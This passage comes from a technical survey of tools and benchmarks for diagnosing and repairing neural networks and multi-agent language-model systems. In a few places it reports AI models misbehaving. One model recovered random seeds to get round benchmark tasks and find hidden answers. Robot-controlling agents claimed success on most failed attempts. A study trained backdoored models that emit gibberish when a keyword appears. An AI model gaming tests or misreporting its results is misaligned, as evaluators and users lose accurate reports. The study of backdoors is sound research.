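GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026, for which no comparable test seems to exist. Newer models are probably better at this task. An agent such as Codex could also run the training program, look at the results and test its own fix, while GPT-4 had to answer from the text alone. Repeating the experiment with the same programs would not reliably measure newer models' ability, because Kim and colleagues have published their benchmark and those models may have trained on it. A convincing test would need recent faults from private projects, with data and networks of realistic size.

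### Diagnosing a trained network

A correct training program can still produce a network that fails on certain inputs, for example because the training data contain too few dark images. To find such causes, engineers can collect the failing inputs and group them by what they have in common.

The simplest way to diagnose a model's failures is to sort them by recorded conditions such as light or weather. Each condition's share of the failures must then be compared with its share of all inputs. If 60 out of 100 failures occur on dark images, this suggests that darkness is the cause only if fewer than 60% of all images are dark. Watson and colleagues' figures for TaxiNet do suggest a link with darkness, since the network recognised the heading at a far higher rate in bright images than in dark ones. To confirm that darkness is the cause, engineers would have to add dark images to the training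 data, retrain the network and see whether the difference shrinks.

This approach can reveal only conditions that somebody thought to record. Software can instead group inputs by the values they produce inside the network. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that turns such groups into explicit rules. The tool runs the network on many labelled inputs and records the outputs of the neurons in one layer, usually near the end. It then trains a decision tree to predict from these values whether the network's answer is right. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "neuron 4 is above 0.7 and neuron 2 is at most 5.02". The tool keeps the paths on which the network was right for every training example or wrong for every one.

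In a test on a classifier of handwritten digits, one rule with seven conditions picked out 54 training images. All of them were misclassified, and they made up half of the network's mistakes on the training data. On new images, 80% of those the rule picked out were misclassified, and it caught only 30% of all mistakes. The rule is still useful for diagnosis, because an engineer can look at the 54 images and try to see what they share, but it would miss most errors if used as a monitor during operation.

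Other rules are less informative than one would expect from their coverage and error rates. One covers 78% of the correctly recognised 5s among new images, with no errors. But its conditions apply to a layer of ten neurons, apparently one for each digit, and do little more than require a high score for 5 and limit the other scores.

Prophecy can also try to prove a rule with the verifier Marabou. It takes the rule that covers the most examples for a given answer, draws a box around those examples, and checks whether any input in the box that fits the rule's range of neuron values could get a different answer. If the proof fails or takes too long, Prophecy narrows the question, first to the neuron values of one example and then to that example's exact input. This last proof always succeeds, because it covers a single image whose answer is already known. Anyone who relies on such a proof therefore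 has to check how far Prophecy narrowed the question. The rule about misclassified images can't be proved this way, because no formula defines which digit a picture shows.

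## Experiments on repairing trained networks

Once engineers know which inputs a network gets wrong, they can adjust the training data and retrain it, or look for the weights behind the mistakes and change only those. Researchers have built dozens of tools that automate one approach or the other. Most lack the guarantees of the linear-programming repairs, so only tests can show whether a repair worked and what else it changed.

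### Retraining on chosen or generated images

The tool HUDD groups a network's failures by their likely cause. For each image that the network gets wrong, HUDD computes a heatmap of the neurons that contributed most to the answer, then groups images with similar heatmaps. One group might consist mostly of dark images. HUDD then searches a separate collection for images that resemble each group and retrains the network with them.

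Engineers do much the same by hand. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) quotes a researcher whose network was especially bad at recognising names that sounded like they came from one ethnic group. The researcher found datasets with many such names and retrained the network.

DeepRepair generates the extra images itself by training a second model to apply the visual style of the failing images to ordinary training images. If a network fails in fog, for example, DeepRepair can produce foggy versions of labelled images, so nobody has to label new ones. This helps only if the failing images differ from the training images in visual style. It would not teach the network to recognise a type of vehicle missing from the training images.

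### Searching for better weights

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that retraining is too imprecise for fixing a few specific errors. Their tool, Arachne, changes only some of the weights that lead into the final layer. To choose them, it runs the failing inputs through the network and measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly and how much each weight contributes to the output. It excludes any weight if another scores higher on both measures.

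Arachne then searches for better values with a swarm of candidate patches. Each patch is a list of new values for the chosen weights. At every step it moves towards the best values it has found so far and the best that any patch has found. The score of a patch is

(failures fixed + 1) / (loss on failing inputs + 1) + (correct inputs kept + 1) / (loss on correct inputs + 1)

Suppose the search uses 10 failing and 100 correct inputs, with losses of 3 and 0.1 respectively. The unrepaired network scores 1/4 + 101/1.1 ≈ 92. A patch that fixes eight failures, breaks five correct inputs and changes the losses to 0.5 and 0.2 scores 9/1.5 + 96/1.2 = 86. The search would rank the unrepaired network higher, although the patched network gets three more inputs right. The score therefore protects correct behaviour, but only on the sampled inputs, and how strongly it does so depends on how many correct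 inputs the engineer includes.

Arachne reduced the most frequent type of misclassification by 27.5% in a classifier of small colour photographs, without additional training data. Sohn and colleagues see such patches as a stopgap until a team can retrain the network. They created errors for their experiments by stopping training early, so they did not know which weights were responsible. They could check whether changing the weights Arachne selected helped, but not whether those weights had caused the errors.

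Other tools use different methods to choose which weights to change. CARE estimates each neuron's causal effect on the unwanted behaviour, then searches for new weight values. I-REPAIR looks for weights that influence the network's behaviour on failing inputs more than on correctly handled ones, then continues ordinary training on those weights alone. It is intended for teams that no longer have the original training data.

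*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool, SHARPEN. It ranks the layers by how much they contribute to the wrong answers, then ranks the neurons within the worst layers. As it searches for a repair, it learns which weights should change together. On a score that combines repair with accuracy, SHARPEN beat earlier tools by up to 11% at removing backdoors and up to 12% at reducing unfairness. The repaired networks usually lost less than 2% of their accuracy. But to locate a backdoor, SHARPEN compares the faulty network with a clean version of it, and an engineer who has a clean version could use that instead of repairing the faulty one.

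### Sixteen tools on the same five networks

Most developers tested their tools on networks they chose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. You et al. therefore ran 16 tools on the same five image classifiers. The smallest has 8 layers and recognises handwritten digits, and the largest has 249 layers and distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object. They used one set of images to repair each network, a second to choose the best version and a third to measure the result.

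| What the tool changes | Mean change in accuracy | Errors repaired | New errors, as a share of all test images | Tools usable on all five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | +0.17% | 14.8% | 1.94% | 3 of 6 |
| Layers | −0.50% | 6.0% | 0.94% | 0 of 2 |
| Neurons | −1.01% | 7.3% | 1.72% | 5 of 8 |

The first column of figures is relative to the original accuracy. The averages leave out every case in which a tool lowered accuracy by more than 10%, which makes tools that change the whole network look best. All five such cases involved whole-network tools. Counting each as a 10% loss would lower their average from +0.17% to about −1.5%, the worst of the three groups. HUDD and DeepRepair never lowered accuracy this much, so the risk depends on the particular tool.

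Accuracy also does not show how many predictions a repair changes. One classifier was right on 66% of its 10,000 test images. A tool called Editable Training repaired about 36% of its errors, or roughly 1,260 images, but also introduced errors on about 1,240 images that the classifier had gotten right, so accuracy barely changed. The tool GenMuNN caused almost no such regressions, but it repaired nothing on four of the five networks. Tools repaired more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy in only 11 of the 63 usable combinations of tool and network.

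Repairs can also change properties other than accuracy. HUDD was among the best tools for accuracy, but it made the networks more vulnerable to attacks that make small changes to the input to cause errors. Apricot, another whole-network tool, cut the success rate of such attacks on the digit classifier by about 70%. Fairness usually changed little, but on a face classifier, one layer tool made a measure of unequal treatment by race 44% worse, while INNER, a neuron tool, improved it by 34%.

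Most tools did worse on larger networks. Apricot trains 20 additional networks to decide how to adjust the weights. It repaired over 70% of the digit classifier's errors but only 2.6% of a larger photograph classifier's errors, and it reduced the largest network's accuracy by more than a tenth. Arachne ran for almost eight hours on the largest network and repaired about 0.3% of its errors.

For tasks in which people rely on a network behaving as it has before, such as medical diagnosis, You and colleagues recommend repair tools that cause few regressions, including Fu and Li's REASSURE. But REASSURE needs at least three fully connected layers in a row and worked on only two of the five networks. A more widely usable remedy is to keep the old network and average its scores with the repaired network's. This and similar methods reduced the side effects of repair in tests, but they require running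 two networks.

### Why companies rarely use these tools

According to You and colleagues, industry has not adopted these tools for two reasons. Developers do not trust the published results, partly because some researchers used test images for the repair itself. They also fear that a tool will improve accuracy but reduce robustness or fairness, or change behaviour that users have come to expect. The comparison of the 16 tools suggests that this fear is justified.

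Both reasons come from interviews with 22 developers in *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The interviews were about testing systems that keep changing, not about repair tools in particular. Three of the four researchers involved also worked on the comparison. The reasons are plausible, but the interviews are weak evidence of how industry as a whole sees repair.

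*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), which describes a case from Fujitsu, supports the concern about side effects. It explains that companies with high reliability requirements need updates with as few regressions as possible, but that regressions are hard to control because updates depend on data. The engineers wanted to update a classifier of car images without regressions in one particular class. They started from NeuRecover, a tool that uses earlier versions of a network to find weights it can safely change, and suppressed the regressions after customising the tool's objective.

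The four people Zohra and Johnson interviewed were sceptical of fully automatic repair. One said that a tool can check whether data have the right shape but that deeper problems need a person. Another warned that a tool that tries to do everything has to make more assumptions, some of which will soon stop being true. All four were academic researchers, and only one mentioned industry experience, so their views may not be typical of people in companies.

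### Language models that edit weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model OpenAI had released in September, can read and change another network's weights directly, without training it. They call this weight-space programming. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes one of the repairs, in which GPT-6 Astra fixed a failing controller for a simulated car in a single reply by changing 3.5% of the controller's weights.

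*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that editing 0.016% of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that the edits raised the score by stopping the model from getting stuck in loops, not by making it better at mathematics. They also report that the gain shrinks sharply when the model samples its words differently. Stopping the loops is still a useful repair, because a model stuck in a loop never gives an answer.

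Goworek and colleagues repeated several of the MIT experiments in three days. In one, GPT-6 Astra starts from weights that are all zero and writes a network that plays the video game Breakout. The model appears to devise a simple program, such as "predict where the ball will land and move there", and to encode it in the weights. The network from the original experiment uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Two language models translated it back into Python code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

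This works much less well when nobody can write down a good program. GPT-6 Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits classified only 50% of the test images correctly. A trained network of the same structure reached 97%, and comparing each image with the average image of each digit reached 82%.

### When the weights contain the answer

Repairing a trained network differs from writing a new one because the trained network may contain no readable program. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested both tasks with WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks, most of them with several different networks. GPT-6 Astra could analyse the weights with its own Python programs and run a network up to 50 times, but it could not train a network or fit weights to the network's outputs.

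The table shows how many problems the model solved, grouped by what determines the correct answer. In some problems, the network's weights alone determine it. In others, it also depends on stated statistical assumptions. In the rest, it depends on how the network behaves on real data, such as photographs, that the model is never given.

| Task | All problems | Weights alone | Weights and stated assumptions | Unseen data |
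|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 84 of 138 (61%) | 59 of 59 | – | 25 of 79 |
| Diagnosis | 108 of 121 (89%) | 9 of 9 | 99 of 112 | – |
| Verification | 47 of 72 (65%) | 15 of 15 | – | 32 of 57 |
| All ten kinds of task | 1,218 of 1,461 (83%) | 448 of 448 | 256 of 271 | 514 of 742 |

In one group of repair problems, the researchers took a network with a known symmetry and overwrote some of its neurons. If a network treats left and right alike, for example, each neuron has a mirror image, so a damaged neuron can be restored from its intact counterpart. GPT-6 Astra had to find the damaged neurons and restore them, and it solved all 34 problems.

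GPT-6 Astra did far worse at undoing bad training. In the group with the most failures, the researchers had further trained the last layers of a cat and dog breed classifier on photographs with the names of similar breeds mixed up. GPT-6 Astra had to reverse the damage without any photographs, and it failed on 31 of 43 problems. In all 43, it chose the size of the correction by judgement and never ran the repaired network.

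It was also bad at judging other repairs. One verification task presents ten proposed repairs of a damaged classifier and asks which of them restore its accuracy. On the four hardest versions, where the proposals came within 3 to 6 percentage points of the required accuracy, it solved only 2 of 27 problems. An automatic repair tool needs a way to check whether its repairs have worked. An engineer with a labelled test set could measure the accuracy directly, so the result is most relevant when such data are missing.

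In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined closely, GPT-6 Astra had relied on a false assumption. One task was to merge pairs of similar breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's final layer. The classifier scores each breed by multiplying an image's features by that breed's weights and adding the results. GPT-6 Astra averaged, or nearly averaged, the two breeds' weights and failed on all ten networks. Suppose one breed has weights (4, 0), the other has (0, 4), and a photograph of the first breed has features (1, 0). The photograph originally scores 4 for its breed, but the averaged weights (2, 2) reduce that to 2, so an unrelated class with a score of 3 would win.

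Taking the larger weight in each position gives (4, 4) and keeps the score at 4. Since the features are never negative, this rule never lowers either breed's score. It solved eight of the ten problems. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the features are never negative, it found the rule by itself.

Running the edited network on suitable inputs would reveal many such errors. Among the problems that depend on unseen data, GPT-6 Astra failed 41% of those in which it never ran a network and 20% of those in which it did. The two groups contain different problems, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Running the network does not help if the inputs are unsuitable. In another task, the model tested its result on artificial images that did not trigger the error.

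The pass rates are somewhat generous because Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani counted a miss only if they could show that a permitted method solves the problem. This excluded 149 misses, and including them lowers the overall rate from 83% to 76%. They also had to rebuild some tasks because GPT-6 Astra had found a way to bypass them. In 15 cases, it worked out the random numbers that had set a network's initial weights, which helped it find hidden answers. After they fixed this, its passes on one of the tasks fell from four in five attempts to none.

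### Newer models

WEBench's findings about what language models cannot do are already partly out of date. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave seven other models 30 problems from ten tasks on which GPT-6 Astra had done badly. GPT-6 Astra had solved 13 of these, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 23, Gemini 4 Neon 18 and GPT-6.1 Sol 17, while none of the three open-weight models solved more than six. Only GPT-6.2 Astra repaired the classifiers that mixed up breeds.

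The comparison exaggerates the progress, because selecting one model's worst results makes any other model look good. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on all the problems from those ten tasks was 59%, which is a fairer baseline than 13 out of 30. Thirty problems is also a small sample, and Claude Fable 5.2 had helped to write the tasks. Still, the increase from 59% to 97% is large and shows that most of these repairs are possible without the original data.

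But the networks are small. None of the trained ones has more than about 400,000 weights, and none is a language model.

### Writing networks that are easy to prove correct

A language model can also write a network that is easy to prove correct. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) examined 15 small networks that a language model had written from plain-language specifications, for tasks such as checking card numbers and finding the shortest route through a graph. They proved 12 of them correct for every input in a stated range, usually in seconds.

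One of the 12 networks, which computes the day of the week, needed a repair first. It was wrong by one day for every date because the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5. After correcting the constant, the researchers ran the network on every date from 1600 to 2399, which took eight seconds and proved the repair complete. Trained networks can rarely be repaired this way because no single weight in them represents the day on which the calendar starts.

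The proofs also cover rounding. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic represents all whole numbers up to 2²⁴ exactly. The weights of most of these networks are whole numbers or short binary fractions, so each neuron adds whole multiples of some small unit. If the absolute values of its terms never add up to more than 2²⁴ units, no partial sum needs rounding, whatever the order of addition. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose result depends on the order, fails this check because the absolute values of its terms add up to 2²⁵ + 1. When a network passes the check, running it on every input is a proof that holds for any order of addition. The proof does not hold for chips that use 16-bit arithmetic.

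Bhattacharjee and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks for 30 new specifications, and they proved 25 of the first attempts exactly correct. The other five, which calculate taxes, were within 11 cents of the correct amount at every whole-dollar income. An open model with 27 billion weights succeeded on 23 of the 30.

These guarantees are strong, but they apply to tasks that ordinary code can already do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a program is simpler when the rule is used on its own. Written networks may be useful when a chip runs only neural networks or when a system mixes exact and learned parts. They do not help with a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write the specification the language model would need.

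### Repairing large language models

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests whether language models can edit networks of up to 7 billion weights. The largest of these networks are much larger than any in WEBench or in the comparison of 16 tools. The repair tasks include stopping a model from repeating itself, making it flatter users less, and fixing failing controllers in physics simulations.

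A repair's score is the share of the possible improvement it achieves, multiplied by e^(−2.23·D), minus small deductions for the size of the edit and the computing time. D is the drop on a general test, so the multiplier penalizes damage to other abilities. For example, an edit that achieves 60% of the possible improvement but lowers the general test result by 10 percentage points (D = 0.1) scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 before the deductions.

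Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40 on the 13 repair tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.57 on the nine it attempted. On four tasks about reasoning loops, Claude Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while the other two models tested scored zero on all four. Marasini and colleagues conclude that the models largely failed to fix specific behaviours without damaging general abilities, and that none came close to matching a repair found by training.

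The scores probably understate what an engineer could achieve with the same models. WeightBench forbids training and strictly limits how often a model may run the network, whereas an engineer can test an edited model on thousands of prompts and discard edits that do damage. Runs flagged for possible rule-breaking also score zero until someone reviews them, which affected 11 of Claude Opus 5.5's 77 runs. The results include neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2. But You and colleagues found a similar difficulty with side effects in conventional tools, and side effects are harder to test for in a language model, which has far more abilities to damage than an image classifier.

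Diagnosis from the weights alone is no more advanced. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models, with 190 million weights, to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of one such model and one clean model as plain text, and did not let it run code. It identified the poisoned model in all ten attempts when the poisoned examples were in the training from the start, and in seven out of ten when they came at the end. It never found the keyword or worked out what the model would do, so an engineer would not know which behaviour to remove.

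Some repairs are impossible because the model never learned the skill. An edit can restore an ability that a fault was blocking, as it did when Qwen stopped looping, but it can hardly add knowledge the model never had. Some WeightBench tasks require a model to distinguish blocked abilities from missing ones, and the Claude models did about as well as random guessing on them. A repair agent with this weakness could keep changing weights, and damaging other abilities, in search of a skill the network does not have.

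## Experiments on finding the fault in language-model agent systems

Developers who build an agent on another company's language model usually cannot change the model's weights, so when the agent fails, they look for a mistake in its prompt, tools or workflow (the order in which the parts of the system act and pass on results). Their main evidence is the log of the run, a list of steps such as messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Many systems combine several agents with different roles, so the log also records which agent took each step.

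Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step at fault from the log of a failed run. Doing this by hand is slow. Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that experts needed about half an hour for a run of 33 steps.

### Two definitions of the fault

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, define the fault as the earliest step whose correction would reverse the failure. Let Ω(τ) be 1 if the run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let R(τ, t, a′) be the run that results from replacing the action at step t with a corrected action a′ and running all later steps again. For a failed run, the fault is the smallest t for which

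Ω(R(τ, t, a′)) = 1

The definition must limit what counts as a correction, because a perfect first step could state the answer to the whole task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore ask for a minimal correction that removes a local error without giving away the solution.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run can still recover until that agent misses it.

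Suppose a team of agents has to calculate the stopping distance of an aircraft that taxis at 15.4 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The right answer is 19.8 metres.

1. The planner assigns the work and tells the checker to compare every figure with the source document.
2. The researcher reports the speed as 15.4 knots, which is 7.9 metres per second.
3. The calculating agent works out 7.9²/(2 × 6) ≈ 5.2 metres.
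4. The checker repeats the arithmetic, does not open the source, and approves the result.
5. The writer reports 5.2 metres.

Correcting step 2 would have led to the right answer, so the researcher is at fault under the correction definition. Under the inevitability definition, the checker is at fault in step 4. If the planner had assigned the checker only the arithmetic, the checker would have done its job and the fault would be in step 2 under both definitions.

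Both answers are useful, but they suggest different repairs. Making the checker open the source might also catch other misread figures. The definition also affects test scores, since a method that names step 2 would be right under one benchmark's definition and wrong under another's.

### Ways of finding the faulty step

The simplest method is to give the log to a language model, called a judge, and ask it which step is faulty. The judge can read the whole log at once, go through it one step at a time, or repeatedly choose the half that contains the fault until one step is left. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, reading everything at once found the exact step in 28% of runs, going step by step in 17% and halving in 13%. Halving fails if any choice is wrong. A log of 64 steps takes six choices, and if each is right 75% of the time, all six are right only 18% of the time.

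In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed RCTA for long logs. A language model summarises the log in segments and uses the summaries to shortlist suspicious steps. It then reads the original text of those steps together with the instructions the agent had received, and judges whether the error was already in the instructions.

Replay tests a suspected fault by changing one step and rerunning the system from there. AgenTracer starts at the first step of a failed run, corrects it, replays the run, and moves on to the next step until a replay succeeds. This is better evidence than a judge's opinion, but language models are partly random, so a replay can succeed by luck. If each replay has a 10% chance of succeeding by luck and the real fault is in step 10, the search has a 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61% chance of stopping at one of the nine earlier steps. Repeating every replay would reduce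 this risk but require many more runs. On TraceElephant, adding replay to an agent that could search the log raised exact-step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Injecting a fault labels the faulty step without a search for it. AgenTracer takes a successful run, corrupts one step and replays the rest. If the run now fails, the corrupted step is the fault. Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected over 2,000 labelled runs by search and by fault injection, and used them to train a judge with 8 billion weights. The judge beat much larger general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18% on natural failures.

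Dependency graphs record which steps led to which. In *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists everything that looks wrong and links two steps if the earlier one was necessary and sufficient for the later one. In the aircraft example, a link from step 2 to step 3 would move suspicion from the wrong distance to the misread speed. The model then predicts how correcting nearby steps would change the outcome, without rerunning any agent. The method raised exact-step accuracy by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. But it depends on the model drawing the right links. FALAT, another method based on dependencies, came last of six on LongRCA Bench, with 2.8%.

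In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple linear formulas that score each step of a run using the numbers inside the judge model as it processes the log. When asked directly, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights found the exact faulty step in at most 14% of short runs, while a probe of the same model found it in 48%. The researchers then identified the parts of the network that attend most to the faulty step, took a majority vote among them, and fed the result into the parts that write the answer, which raised the model's own accuracy to 30%.

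Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models hold knowledge that does not appear in their answers. But the comparison favours the probes, because only the probes were trained on labelled runs. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that uses only words and short strings of characters as input. It found 37% of the faulty steps in short runs from the same benchmark. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from patterns in the labelled data, not from hidden knowledge.

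### Accuracy on natural failures

The short runs come from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs labelled by experts. The paper that introduced it reported best results of 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. The table shows the best 2026 results on this benchmark and two harder ones. The two figures in each row can come from different models.

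| Benchmark | Average steps per run | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 9 | 67% | 52% |
| Who&When, long runs | 29 | 82% | 39% |
| TraceElephant | 27 | 67% | 33% |
| LongRCA Bench, all 1,140 runs | 156 | 51% | 24% |
| LongRCA Bench, sample of 200 | about 160 | 65% | 32% |

Zheng and colleagues' results for Who&When show clear progress, with GPT-5.6 Terra leading on the short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. But judging by their percentages, they tested only 28 long runs, so 39% means 11 runs. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen its labels in training.

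TraceElephant records what each agent received as well as what it produced. Removing the inputs and the description of the system cut exact-step accuracy from 30% to 17%, a much larger effect than adding replay had. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably locate the fault in at least 21% of Who&When runs because those logs contain only outputs. Better logging therefore seems an easy first step toward diagnosing agents. In the tests reported in the table, the judge also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the best exact-step accuracy fell to 28%.

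LongRCA Bench covers programming, travel planning and web tasks, and excludes runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, such as an outage of a language-model service. Half of the faults occur at least 48 steps before the end of the run. In one run, an agent recorded a nightly hotel price as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but not this one.

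The agent-level result on the full benchmark is less impressive than it looks, because always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would score 40%. Stronger models helped only a little. On the sample, RCTA correctly identified 27% of the faulty steps with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with Kimi K3. The choice of method mattered more, since GPT-5.6 Sol identified only 17% when it read the whole log at once. None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

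### Planted errors are easier to find

Labelling natural failures takes a lot of work, so *Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures by replaying successful runs exactly up to some point and then injecting an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs. Duan and colleagues' word-based program found the exact step of the error in 91% of the 6,257 text runs. The same method found the exact step in only 27% of TraceElephant's natural failures, even though they had trained it on other runs from that benchmark.

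Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explain much of this gap. They tested a classifier that reads each step on its own, so it cannot compare a claim with what happened earlier. In 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, the classifier picked the planted error every time. The planted steps are worded differently from the others, and in 310 of these runs the agent's written reasoning also stops right after the error.

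Xu and Gao then fine-tuned judges on these runs. The judges scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Judges without this training lost at most nine points. Duan and colleagues' program probably relies on similar cues, because it still found 87% of the planted errors after they masked the content words. On agent systems that were not in its training data, it found 49%, no better than always blaming the last step.

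The mix of planted and natural errors in a benchmark can also affect which method looks best. On AFTraj, which contains both, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50% of the errors overall. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. GPT-4.1 would therefore be the better choice for debugging real agents.

AgenTracer's judge also learned partly from planted errors, but its good results on Who&When are some evidence that it learned more than cues specific to those errors. Developers who train a judge on errors planted in their own system should still test it on real failures.

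### Disagreement and joint causes

Experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. In a study by In and colleagues, three experts marked every step they considered faulty in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. Some of these disagreements concern strategy, such as whether an agent should have searched the web before writing code. Others may arise because only some experts mark minor mistakes.

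That second explanation does not fit LongRCA Bench, where each annotator had to choose one step. Pairs of annotators chose the same step 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs the choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements. If annotators are right with probability p and rarely make the same mistake, two of them agree in about p² of cases, so 40% agreement suggests that p is about 63%. By this rough estimate, annotators are much more accurate than RCTA, which achieved 24% to 32%.

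In and colleagues propose ranking the steps by the number of experts who marked them. They score a judge between 0 and 1 by how well its ranking matches the experts'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. In and colleagues conclude that the earlier benchmarks, not the models, are responsible for the poor results on those benchmarks. That conclusion seems too generous to the models on long runs, where the judge is much better than chance but still far from the experts' ranking. Combining one answer each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two OpenAI models raised the long-run score to 0.50. This is a practical improvement because it takes no more calls than asking one model three times.

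Some failures have several causes. Suppose the calculating agent in the aircraft example also forgets the factor of 2 and divides by 6, so the final answer is 10.4 metres. Correcting only the speed gives 39.5 metres, and correcting only the formula gives 5.2. Neither correction alone gives the correct answer of 19.8, so no step counts as the fault under the correction definition. In such cases, Wang, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most, but here either correction moves the answer further from the correct one. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) avoids the problem by predicting a set of steps. Its method learns only from successful runs, which need no labels.

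Fair scoring is harder when the answer is a set of agents. In Aegis, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 21%.

### From diagnosis to repair

A developer who knows that the researcher misread the units could add a line to the prompt telling the researcher to copy the unit with every number, add a tool that rejects numbers without units, or change the workflow to send the source document to the checker. The tool is ordinary code, so developers can test or even verify it by ordinary methods. The prompt is easier to change, but the new line becomes part of the input on every later task and could cause regressions on those tasks.

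*LEAF* (2026) tested language models that control robots. After a failed attempt, fresh agents tried the same task again with different amounts of information about the failure. Those that knew only that the attempt had failed repeated the same bad choice, such as never removing a transparent lid. Agents that knew the hidden cause recovered more often, so diagnosis was the main obstacle. Agents also had trouble noticing failures, and claimed success in 85% of failed attempts on two tasks where failures are hard to see. Sometimes they undid their own work, for example by knocking blocks out of place while closing a lid. Claude Opus 5.5 broke an earlier completed step in 36% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in about half.

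*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces suspicious steps in a failed run and reruns the rest, turning 42.7% of failed runs into successes across more than 3,000 problems. Feedback from AgenTracer's judge improved the performance of existing agent systems such as MetaGPT by 4.8% to 14.2%. CausalFlow's figure counts repaired runs, however, and repairing a run does not change the prompt, tools or workflow, so the same fault can return on the next task unless someone turns the correction into a lasting change.

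*RESKILL* (2026) aims to make lasting changes by editing a skill file, a set of written instructions that an agent reuses across tasks. A language model first lists possible explanations for a failure and has to support each with evidence from the log. The edit should be a small, reusable rule rather than a plan for the one task that failed. *AgentCheck* (2026) tests a fix by injecting the same fault and checking whether the agent now handles it. This is a sensible minimum, but an agent that passes such a test with a value in knots might still misread a value in feet.

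Making an agent test its assumptions before it builds on them may work better than diagnosing its failures afterwards. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of programming agents. Failures typically began within the first few steps, mostly because the agent misunderstood the situation, and often stayed hidden until the run could no longer recover.

There is little evidence on how often a diagnosis leads to a fix that holds on new tasks. In their survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing multi-agent systems largely cannot use a diagnosis to change their own structure. Measuring the benefit of such a change also takes many runs. Developers would have to derive the change from one set of failures, freeze it, and compare the old and new versions on other tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise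 in the success rate from 60% to 65%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, they would need almost 1,500 runs of each version.

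## Faults and fixes observed in deployed systems

The benchmarks for diagnosis and repair contain faults that researchers planted or selected. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) catalogued 92 types of fault that developers actually encounter. They read 1,059 discussions and code changes from Stack Overflow and GitHub, but only 149 concerned faults specific to neural networks. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 examples.

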